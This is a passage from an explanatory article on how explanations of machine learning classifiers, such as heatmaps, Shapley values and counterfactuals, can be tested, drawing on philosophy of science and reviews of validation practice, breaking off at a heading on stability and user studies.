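# Testing explanations of machine learning models

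## What is an explanation of a model, and what would it mean to test one?

An explanation of a machine learning model is a claim, in words, about what the model responds to or why its predictions succeed. People want such explanations because many of the models used in hospitals, courts and banks are too complicated for anyone to read. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply them. Most XAI methods take a trained model and produce something a person can look at, such as a coloured map over a photograph or a ranking of the entries in a loan application. A claim that someone bases on this output may not be true of the model, so it needs to be tested.

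The model is usually a classifier, a mathematical function that takes an input and returns a label. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) gives the example of tissue images labelled "cancerous" or "cancer-free". During training, a program runs through many labelled images and adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then measure the model's accuracy on labelled images held back from training.

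A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, can have millions of parameters, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them. Such a model is therefore called a "black box". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. A company could end the secrecy by publishing its formula, but publishing a deep network's parameters would not make it any easier to understand.

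High accuracy on examples held back from training does not reveal what a classifier responds to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christian one, and it labelled 94% of the held-back messages correctly. It gave weight to the word "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. On web pages about atheism and Christianity, its accuracy dropped to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained with many such words removed, did worse on the held-back messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-back accuracy would have meant picking the wrong classifier.

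### The main explanation methods

A heatmap marks how much each part of an image counted towards the output. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known ways to make one, works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the grids of the last such layer and computes how strongly the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if the values in each grid changed. It averages these sensitivities over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. The resulting map is blurry because the software stretches it to the size of the image from a small grid, which is 14 by 14 cells in two standard networks.

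Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide a classifier's output score among the input pixels by passing it back through the network. In their basic rule, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. They show that many ways of dividing the score preserve the total, including one that counts every pixel as evidence in the same direction. A heatmap of these pixel scores therefore reflects choices in the method as well as facts about the network.

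LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides a picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving most influence to the versions closest to the original picture, and highlights the patches with the largest positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain, for example, why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

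Shapley values, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) ranks among the most popular approaches, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players and the prediction as the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a lending model outputs 1 for an applicant with both a job and a clean record, and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added second changes the output from 0 to 1, so each feature receives one half when averaged over the two orders. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value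 and its average. Leaving a feature out is difficult in practice because most models cannot run with missing inputs. The software has to average over substitute values, and it often does this by assuming that the features vary independently, which real features seldom do.

A counterfactual input is a version of the original input, ideally changed as little as possible, that gets a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have obtained it on £45,000. This explanation has the form of a prediction, which the applicant could check by applying again with a higher income. A patient given a similar explanation about a tumour could not check it this way, because they could not return with a different one.

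### A heatmap is a measurement

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, from which one can predict the model's output on samples of a stated kind. On this definition, a heatmap is evidence that helps someone form a hypothesis. Researchers often call the heatmap "the explanation", but the paper objects that it is "only a measurement". It compares the heatmap to the view through a microscope, where nineteenth-century biologists could see a mitochondrion but learn nothing from the picture about its role in producing energy.

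There are two reasons to distinguish a heatmap from a claim such as "the model responds to snow". First, a heatmap is local, in the sense used by Lučić (2022) in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, because it concerns one prediction, whereas the claim also covers pictures not yet taken. Second, a heatmap shows which parts of a picture matter to the prediction but not what the model does with them. Rudin prints two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

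The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on these pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has in effect learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

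Until someone tests the network on pictures of the animal on a beach, it could be responding to either the animal's shape or the background. Both explanations account for its success on the existing data, and they predict different results only on other kinds of pictures.

| Input | If the network responds to the animal's shape | If the network responds to the background |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the existing data | Mostly correct labels | Mostly correct labels |
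| A cow on a sandy beach | "Cow" | "Camel" |
| An empty meadow and an empty desert | Much the same score for both | "Cow" for the meadow, "camel" for the desert |

A heatmap that highlights the grass would suggest, but not establish, that the model relies on the background rather than the object. Testing the model on images of the object on a beach and of an empty meadow can refute either explanation.

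*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives examples of real recognition software correctly labeling cows in Alpine pastures but missing or mislabeling cows on a beach. These failures fit the background explanation but don't establish it, since the light or the waves might also have caused them.

Ribeiro and colleagues removed this doubt by deliberately training a flawed classifier. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a wolf without snow and a husky with snow, both misclassified. Twelve students named snow as a feature the classifier might be using. After seeing LIME's highlighted patches, 25 did, and the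 number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from looking a second time. The patches still clearly helped people form the right claim, but the evidence that it was right came from the 60 further photographs.

The same problem arises outside image recognition. COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use, scores defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race was a factor in the fitted formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can closely match the scores of one that does not. She argues that close agreement with the scores on file therefore cannot show whether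 COMPAS uses race, though she does not claim to know that it ignores race.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose the background explanation passes the beach and empty-meadow tests. It then accounts for the network's outputs, but not for why green backgrounds go with the label "cow". That depends on where farmers keep cows and where people photograph them.

Writers on XAI differ over whether an explanation should be about the model or about the world. For Rudin, an explanation in this field means "an understanding of how a model works", as opposed to "how the world works". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks of a model, "What else can it tell you about the world?" Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which covers the workings of the model, from a broad sense, which includes the real-world reasons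 for its success.

They also show that one can learn what a model responds to without learning how it works. Particle physicists used a network to separate signal from background noise. Adding physically informative quantities to its training data hardly helped, but statistically removing that information from the data ruined its performance. The network had evidently extracted the information unaided. Neither experiment showed how it did so.

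The two targets need different evidence. Researchers can test a claim about what a model responds to by running the model. Running it cannot establish why a feature is associated with the label, because that is a claim about the cows, patients or particles that the data describe. Both kinds of claim matter in medicine. A doctor may want to know whether a classifier responds to the tumour or to an incidental feature of the scan, and a biologist may want to know why a tumour feature the classifier uses is associated with shorter survival.

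### Three kinds of test

When a classifier labels a scan of stained tissue from a patient as cancerous, and a heatmap highlights one cluster of cells, the natural explanation is that the highlighted areas mark tumour. Boge and Mosig use this explanation as their example.

The easiest test uses existing data. If a pathologist has already outlined the tumour on the scan, a researcher can measure how far the outline and the hot area overlap. Selvaraju and colleagues use a simpler version, the "pointing game", on everyday photographs. The map scores a hit if its hottest point falls on an object of the right kind that annotators have marked, and a miss otherwise. The tumour explanation can fail such a check, for instance if the heat falls on empty glass. Passing does not rule out other explanations, because if the tumour happens to be brighter than its surroundings, a classifier that responds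 to bright pixels will produce heat in the same place.

A test on new inputs can distinguish between those two explanations. The researcher brightens or darkens the scan, leaves the tissue as it is, and sees whether the label changes. But the altered scan may resemble nothing in the training data, which could change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to either explanation. Schirris and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting overlapping windows out of a real slide, so that every input is genuine tissue. They shift the window until it includes a neighbouring feature, such as a healthy gland or a group of immune cells, and compare the change in the model's score with the change that the explanation predicts. This method gives the researcher less control, because shifting the window to include the feature also removes tissue at the opposite edge.

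Both of these tests use only images. A second experiment takes a different kind of measurement from the tissue slice itself. Boge and Mosig suggest staining the sample for known cancer genes and seeing whether the stain coincides with the hot areas, or cutting those areas out with a laser and looking for cancer-causing mutations. The scan contains no molecular evidence, so nobody could have read the result from it beforehand. If the hot areas turn out to carry no such mutations, that counts against the claim, the heatmap and the classifier behind it. Boge and Mosig build on the falsifiable-explanation framework of Schuhmacher and colleagues, which makes experiments of this kind the core of its definition of an explanation.

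A favourable result would show that the hot cells are tumour, but not that the classifier responds to them because they are tumour. Testing the rival explanation, that it responds to bright pixels, would also require the retouched scans. The experiment is possible only if someone kept the tissue and a number linking it to the scan. If the samples are lost or anonymous, only the other two tests can be run.

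## Why should an explanation make predictions that could fail?

These tests take effort, and a pathologist who already finds the tumour explanation convincing may see no need for them. The reason to require them comes from a general argument about scientific explanation, which philosophers began long before deep networks existed.

### Explanation as prediction after the fact

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass does. This explanation combines general laws about heat and expansion with particular facts about the thermometer and the water, and together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.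 Hempel and Oppenheim required every sound explanation to imply what it explains in this way. They also required the laws and facts to be true and to be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation.

If an explanation derives an event from laws and facts, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event or the derivation comes first. They considered an explanation incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. Their example is the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. "The network answered 'camel' because of the sand" is incomplete in the same way until someone adds a general claim about how the network treats sand.

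Philosophers came to call this view the symmetry thesis. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, splits it into two claims, both of which have counterexamples. One claim is that every scientific prediction from laws is also an explanation. A sharp fall in a barometer is a counterexample, because it allows people to predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Atmospheric conditions cause both. Sailors before Newton could also predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why they were related. Similarly, a doctor with an accurate but unexplained classifier can make good predictions without being able to explain them.

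The other claim is that every explanation could have served as a prediction. Scriven attacked it in 1959 by pointing to evolutionary biology. Scriven's later essay in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences* gives the example of radiation, which sometimes produces a viable mutation. A biologist may know beyond doubt that radiation caused a particular mutation, even though the sensible bet beforehand, on any given occasion, was that no such mutation would occur. By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph that traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force".

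### Douglas's weaker demand

In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas argues that philosophers went too far in separating explanation from prediction. She agrees that an explanation need not have enabled anyone to foresee the event it explains, but she says it must provide some further predictions that scientists can test. Evolutionary theory easily meets this standard, since it predicts which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human skeleton should lie beside a *Tyrannosaurus*, and roughly how similar the genes of two species should be. Scriven's radiation example meets it too, since exposed organisms should mutate more often than unexposed ones.

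In Douglas's sense, a prediction is a claim about something the predictor does not yet know, even if it happened long ago. A claim about a fossil still in the ground counts, and so would a claim about mutations in a tissue sample frozen years ago.

Her reason for the demand is partly psychological. She cites work by J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling of understanding something can come from hindsight and overconfidence. After an event, people settle on an explanation they would never have constructed in advance. The feeling is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. This matters for heatmaps because experts usually see them together with the model's answer, when a plausible story is easiest to find.

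Douglas also explains why scientists often prefer a specific explanation to a safer, vaguer one. "Something in the planet's conditions is changing" is very likely to be a true account of global warming, but it is almost useless. The explanation that greenhouse gases retain infrared radiation has a greater chance of being wrong, but it gives researchers far more to check. Similarly, "the model responds to something in the tissue" is very likely to be true but gives researchers little to check.

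### What an untestable explanation costs

Douglas gives Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* as examples of explanations that fail her standard. These children's stories explain how the leopard got its spots and the elephant got its trunk. They name causes, but it is hard to draw predictions about other animals from them, and the few one can draw quickly fail.

Boge and Mosig retell a related complaint that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made about their own field in 1979. Some of their colleagues looked for an evolutionary benefit behind every trait, but a trait may also persist because it never did enough harm for natural selection to remove it. Gould and Lewontin objected that these colleagues could never turn out to be wrong, because with enough effort they could always propose another benefit. Their method would have produced a story even for a trait with no benefit,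 so having a story was no evidence of a benefit.

Someone interpreting a heatmap can fall into the same habit. If the heat lies on the tumour, they might say the model has recognised the tumour. If it lies at the edge, they might say the model has recognised how the tumour invades its surroundings, and if it lies some way off, that the model has picked up the immune response. Each claim may be reasonable on its own, but an interpreter who would have accepted any of them has learned very little from the map.

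Boge and Mosig do not conclude that explanations by natural selection are unscientific. They cite Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who in 1994 discussed successful tests of optimality models, which explain a trait as the best available solution to some problem the organism faces. Such tests may or may not also support the general belief that most traits are adaptations. The remedy is to test each proposed benefit separately. Boge and Mosig say this requires a hypothesis precise enough to have definite consequences, and stated conditions under which researchers would reject it.

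In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland argues that scientists who study the past don't work this way. In her account, they rarely reject a hypothesis about a particular past event because a prediction failed, and they often accept one without any successful prediction. The predictions they do make are typically too vague to decide the matter. If she is right, Douglas's standard does not describe how good historical science works. This problem is smaller for claims about what a model responds to, because a researcher can run a classifier on as many new inputs as needed, whereas a geologist cannot repeat an extinction. The problem is more serious for claims about why the patients in an old data set fell ill.

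### Two theses about explanation methods

Boge and Mosig apply Douglas's demand to machine learning in two theses. The descriptive thesis is that the output of an explanation method can help scientists understand the world, and not just the model, if they use it as one step in a larger investigation. Scientists combine the features that a heatmap or a set of Shapley values highlights with what they already know about the subject to form a hypothesis about, for example, how a disease develops. The normative thesis is that the output can help in this way only if researchers make the resulting explanation testable.

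Boge and Mosig's argument for the normative thesis starts from how developers normally train and check a model. The data may all come from one kind of measurement and be peculiar in a way that nobody has noticed. A plausible reading of the heatmap can then be completely wrong, and further checks on the same data may share the fault. Someone who relied on such a reading to work out the features of tumours might propose a useless or harmful treatment. Boge and Mosig value explanation largely because it improves people's ability to act, as the discovery of vitamin C did in the treatment of scurvy. The argument is weaker when nobody acts on the explanation, so a developer who uses a heatmap only to decide what to check next does not need a tested hypothesis.

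### Why graded confirmation

In Karl Popper's account of testing, the best known in philosophy, a theory is scientific if it has consequences that observation could contradict, and a reproducible result that contradicts one of them falsifies the theory. Boge and Mosig agree that explanations should make predictions that could fail, but they do not accept that refutation is all or nothing. They point out that the thresholds for falsification are arbitrary and that philosophers have found it hard even to define falsifiability.

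Even if the tumour explanation is true, no real stain for cancer genes will match the hot areas of the heatmap exactly. A researcher could set a threshold in advance and declare that an overlap below one half refutes the explanation. But an overlap of 0.49 would then count as a refutation and one of 0.51 as a success, although the two results are almost the same evidence.

Boge and Mosig therefore treat testing as a comparison between rival explanations, in which each result makes some more probable and others less. They take this approach from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who illustrates it with Robert Brown's experiments on pollen. Brown saw granules from pollen jittering in water, which fitted the idea that a vital force moved them. He then tried inanimate materials, and their particles moved too. If a vital force caused the motion, these particles should have stayed still, but collisions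 with water molecules explain both observations.

Testing two explanations against each other requires that both fit the existing data and that they cannot both be true, or at least that each makes the other unnecessary. It also requires a new result that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. "The model responds to tumour" and "the model responds to bright pixels" can be such a pair.

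### Measuring explanatory power

Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a result E, which Boge and Mosig adopt:

**explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] ÷ [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]**

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H if E occurs, and P(H | not E) is its probability if E does not occur, both given everything already known. The measure is 1 when H explains E perfectly, 0 when H is irrelevant to E, and −1 when H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

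Let H be the tumour explanation, H′ the bright-pixel explanation, and E the result that the stain coincides with the hot areas. Suppose H and H′ are the only candidates and each starts with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that E has probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.10 if H′ is true.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 classifiers, 500 respond to tumour and 500 to bright pixels. The stain coincides with the hot areas for 475 of the first group and 50 of the second, or 525 in all, so the probability of H after a favourable result is 475 ÷ 525, or about 0.90. The other 475 classifiers give an unfavourable result, and only 25 of them respond to tumour, so the probability of H after such a result is about 0.05. Putting the two unrounded probabilities into the formula gives an explanatory power of about 0.89 for H. The same calculation gives about −0.82 for H′.

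Now suppose the researcher skips the laboratory and asks a pathologist whether the heatmap looks right. A pathologist can find something suspicious in many parts of a diseased slide, so the probability of approval is high under either explanation, perhaps 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if H′ is true.

| | Stain coincides with hot areas | Expert approves the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this result if the model responds to tumour | 0.95 | 0.90 |
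| Probability of this result if it responds to bright pixels | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the tumour explanation after this result | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the tumour explanation after the opposite result | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Explanatory power of the tumour explanation | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Explanatory power of the bright-pixel explanation | −0.82 | −0.17 |

An expert's approval raises the probability of the tumour explanation only from 0.50 to 0.53. It would take about nineteen independent approvals to match one favourable stain, and approvals are unlikely to be independent when all the experts are looking at the same picture. In an earlier paper, Boge and Mosig report similar criticism of the common practice of leaving the judgement to experts, on the grounds that heatmaps can mislead and can be read in more than one way.

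The starting probabilities are a matter of opinion, but even a sceptic would learn more from the stain than from the expert's approval. Someone who gave the tumour explanation a probability of only 0.2 would raise it to 0.70 after a favourable stain and to 0.22 after an approval. The comparison depends much more on the figure of 0.10, which is right only if bright patches of this tissue seldom contain tumour. If tumours in these slides are usually bright, the stain will coincide with the hot areas under either explanation, and the experiment will be little more informative than the expert's opinion.

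The result of a test also depends on which rival explanations are considered. Suppose a third explanation is that the model responds to crowded cell nuclei. If crowding and tumour usually occur together, the stain might have a 0.90 probability of coinciding with the hot areas under this explanation. If all three explanations start at one third, a stain that does coincide reduces the probability of bright pixels to 0.05, but leaves tumour at 0.49 and crowded nuclei at 0.46. To separate those two, a researcher would need a test for which they predict different results, such as one on tissue with crowded nuclei and no cancer.

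A high score for explanatory power does not make a hypothesis probable. Any hypothesis that guarantees the result scores 1, however far-fetched it is.

### Predictions of facts that nobody used

The formula does not include the order of events. The probability of the stain result given the tumour explanation is the same whether the researcher proposed the explanation before or after seeing the stain. Yet many people feel that a successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation than a fact the explanation was built to fit. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report that philosophers disagree considerably about whether it is, and why.

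Douglas finds the best answer in the work of the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). A scientist who already knows the evidence can bend a theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing, and predicting the evidence beforehand removes that chance. Prediction therefore guards against fudging, but it doesn't change the logical relation between theory and evidence. For example, the heatmap interpreter with a story for every pattern was certain to find an explanation that fit, so the fit doesn't support the explanation.

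John Worrall's idea of use-novelty makes the condition more precise. A prediction is use-novel if nobody used the predicted fact to construct the hypothesis, even if the fact was already common knowledge. A stain result that had been in a hospital archive for ten years could still test the tumour explanation, provided that whoever proposed the explanation had not used the result.

Boge and Mosig apply this condition to a network that Wagner and colleagues trained to predict microsatellite instability from tumour images. This instability is a build-up of genetic errors in tumours whose cells can no longer repair mismatched DNA, and it helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. One of the network's heatmaps highlighted mucinous regions, where the tissue is full of mucus. Researchers already knew that these regions are causally linked to the instability, and they needed that link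 to interpret the heatmap as showing that the network picks up effects of the faulty repair. The link therefore could not also test that interpretation. The agreement showed only that the network relies on something the accepted theory already includes. A heatmap that pointed to a feature outside that theory would have given researchers a new prediction to test.

### Is evidence enough without an explanation?

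The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is "link uncertainty", a shortage of good evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, rather than the model's opacity. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move house according to who their neighbours are. To learn about segregation from the model, people need to know how its inputs and outputs relate to the way real people choose where to live, but not how a programmer implemented it.

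Two other philosophers, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, reply that this depends on what understanding means. If it means a better grasp of a subject as a whole, an opaque model can provide it, but then Sullivan's claim is rather weak. If it means knowing why something happens, they think the claim is false. Boge and Mosig agree and give the example of AlphaFold2, the DeepMind network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A huge body of good evidence connects it to real proteins, and scientists know much more about protein shapes because of it. But its predictions do not explain why proteins fold as they do, and the science writer Philip Ball remarked in 2020 that the algorithm evades the protein-folding problem more than it solves it.

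Boge and Mosig disagree with Räz and Beisbart about the remedy. Räz and Beisbart want researchers to understand how a network combines features into an answer, while Boge and Mosig think it is enough to find out which features the network uses and then investigate those features in the world. They cite Guo and colleagues, who took AlphaFold2's confidence score for each part of a predicted structure as a sign of how rigid that part is. Guo and colleagues compared this interpretation with simulations of how proteins move, and the explanation came from the simulations.

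Sullivan's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the demand to open the black box than to the demand for tests. A second experiment on the tissue provides evidence about the link between the model and the world, so someone who agrees with Sullivan has as much reason to want it as Boge and Mosig do.

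## How are explanations validated today?

Boge and Mosig want explanations that further experiments could provide evidence against. Researchers in explainable AI usually rely on easier checks, and some publish explanations supported only by a few convincing examples. Several reviews have measured how common each practice is.

### How many papers test their explanations

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report the lowest count. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for work on explainable or interpretable AI and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people helped evaluate the method. They read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported a study with human participants. That is 54% of the relevant papers they read, but only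 0.7% of the 18,254.

The 0.7% is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. A paper entered the smaller group only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". Neither "a user study" nor "twelve radiologists rated the heatmaps" would have matched. The search also did not cover tests that involve no people. Suh and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

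Keyword searches are also a poor way to find work on evaluating explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that researchers usually introduce new evaluation methods in papers about new explanation methods, and that they share no vocabulary for them. Of the 362 papers in the review, 6 came from searching databases and 317 from following up references, but the reviewers had designed the database search mainly to find earlier reviews.

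Reading whole papers gives higher figures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look right and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the subject.

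In medicine, researchers often look at their heatmaps but seldom test them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that applied explanation methods to dental X-rays, scans and photographs. In 56 of them, researchers checked whether the explanations made anatomical sense, mostly by eye. Experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies, and researchers formally compared them with regions marked by annotators in six studies. None of the 61 studies tested faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

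Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, looked for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Although their search terms included words for doctors and surveys, they rejected 90 papers after reading them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They kept 51 studies, which had a median of ten clinicians. They rated about 60% of these studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically received that rating.

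### What researchers measure

Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12. The two that matter most here are correctness, their name for faithfulness, and coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. The other ten include completeness, compactness, and continuity, which requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Most of the papers that measured anything covered only one or two properties. Seventy-three papers covered only one, often coherence, which an explanation can have without being true of the model.

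Dembinsky and colleagues extended this work. They sorted more than 400 metrics, all of which a computer can calculate without human participants, into 41 groups. They also recorded how far each group intervenes in the model or its data:

| What the metric requires | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| The model's outputs or internal values as well | 13 |
| Altered inputs | 7 |
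| An altered model, for instance one with scrambled parameters | 6 |
| Special data or a special model for which the right answer is known | 2 |

Of the 41 groups of metrics, 26 change neither the input nor the model. These group counts don't show how often researchers use each metric. The two groups with the most papers are comparison with a known or annotated answer (119 papers) and removal of supposedly important parts of the input (75). Few of the metrics have an agreed threshold for a good result.

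### Judging a heatmap by eye or against an outline

Suppose again that a classifier labels a tissue scan cancerous and a heatmap highlights one cluster of cells. Five common checks could each refute a different claim:

| Check | Claim it could refute | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | A pathologist would consider the highlighted area relevant | Existing scans |
| Overlap with an outline | The heat falls on the tumour | Existing scans and outlines |
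| Deletion and insertion | The hot pixels matter more to this prediction than the others | Copies of existing scans with parts removed |
| Stability | The heatmap barely changes when the scan barely changes | Slightly altered copies of existing scans |
| User study | People do a task better with the heatmap | New data about people, usually with existing scans |

None of these claims is the tumour explanation itself.

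In expert judgement, a pathologist looks at the heatmap and decides whether it makes sense. If it doesn't, either the classifier or the explanation method could be at fault. For example, if the classifier relied on a pen mark on the slide, a faithful heatmap would highlight the mark and look wrong to the pathologist. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a heatmap can look convincing even when both the classifier and the method are flawed.

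Researchers can replace this impression with a number by comparing the heatmap with a region outlined by a pathologist. They first choose a threshold, and the pixels above it form the heatmap's region. Suppose this region covers 200 pixels, the pathologist's covers 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 400 pixels, so their intersection over union, a standard measure, is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, which gives 200 ÷ 500, or 0.40. Both measures range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

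Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, object to treating the outline as the right answer. A mismatch may reveal a flaw in the classifier rather than in the explanation, and some decisions have several equally valid explanations. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that an unfaithful heatmap can still match the outline if the model relies on surroundings that usually accompany the target. Even a heatmap that doesn't depend on the model can score well. For example, if most objects in a set of photographs are near the centre, a map that always highlights the centre will match many of their outlines.

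### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order, from hottest to coldest on the heatmap, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the heatmap correctly shows which pixels matter, the score should fall quickly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the result as the area under the curve of these scores, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

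Suppose a scan is divided into four equal patches, A to D, and has a cancer score of 0.90. One heatmap ranks the patches A, B, C, D from hottest to coolest, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Patches removed | None | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when A goes first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score when D goes first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Each step removes a quarter of the scan, so the area under each stretch of the curve is a quarter of the average of the scores at its two ends. For the first heatmap, these averages are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. They add up to 1.30, so the total area is a quarter of that, or about 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the second heatmap, so the first does better on this test.

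This result counts against the claim that patch D matters most to the classifier. But if patch A contains the tumour and is also the brightest patch, the result cannot show whether the classifier relies on the tumour or on bright pixels.

Real tests use much smaller steps. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) used 500 photographs and replaced 1.8% of the pixels at a time with heavily blurred ones, which takes about 56 steps per photograph. Researchers also apply the test to newer systems, such as vision-language models, which write text about pictures. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for one such model, based on the likelihood of its original answer after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels were changed.

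### Why removing pixels causes trouble

Deletion goes beyond the existing data, because the researcher runs the model on images it has not processed before. But a slide with a region replaced by a grey square has the same weakness as a retouched scan, because it resembles nothing in the training data. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or the square itself may have lowered the score. Blurring the region instead avoids the square's sharp edges, but the classifier may react to the blur.

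ROAR ("remove and retrain") tries to fix this. The researcher uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaces, say, the top 30% with a uniform colour. They then train a new classifier on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new classifier was trained on images with replaced pixels, their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still much lower than the original classifier's, the replaced pixels probably contained information about the label.

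The drawback is that this accuracy is measured on a different classifier. Suppose the original classifier relied on pen marks and the heatmaps correctly highlighted them. With the pen marks gone, the new classifier can learn to recognise tumour instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct heatmaps get a bad score. ROAR is therefore better evidence about which pixels contain useful information than about which ones the original classifier used.

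The new classifier can also learn to recognize cancerous slides by the shape of the holes, for example if the heatmaps for those slides tend to produce round ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a variant called ROAD, which reduces this problem by filling the holes with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. The same review reports that ROAR can rank explanation methods differently depending on whether the researcher removes the most important or the least important pixels first. ROAD's results also vary with the model, the data set and the length of training.

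### Stability and user studies

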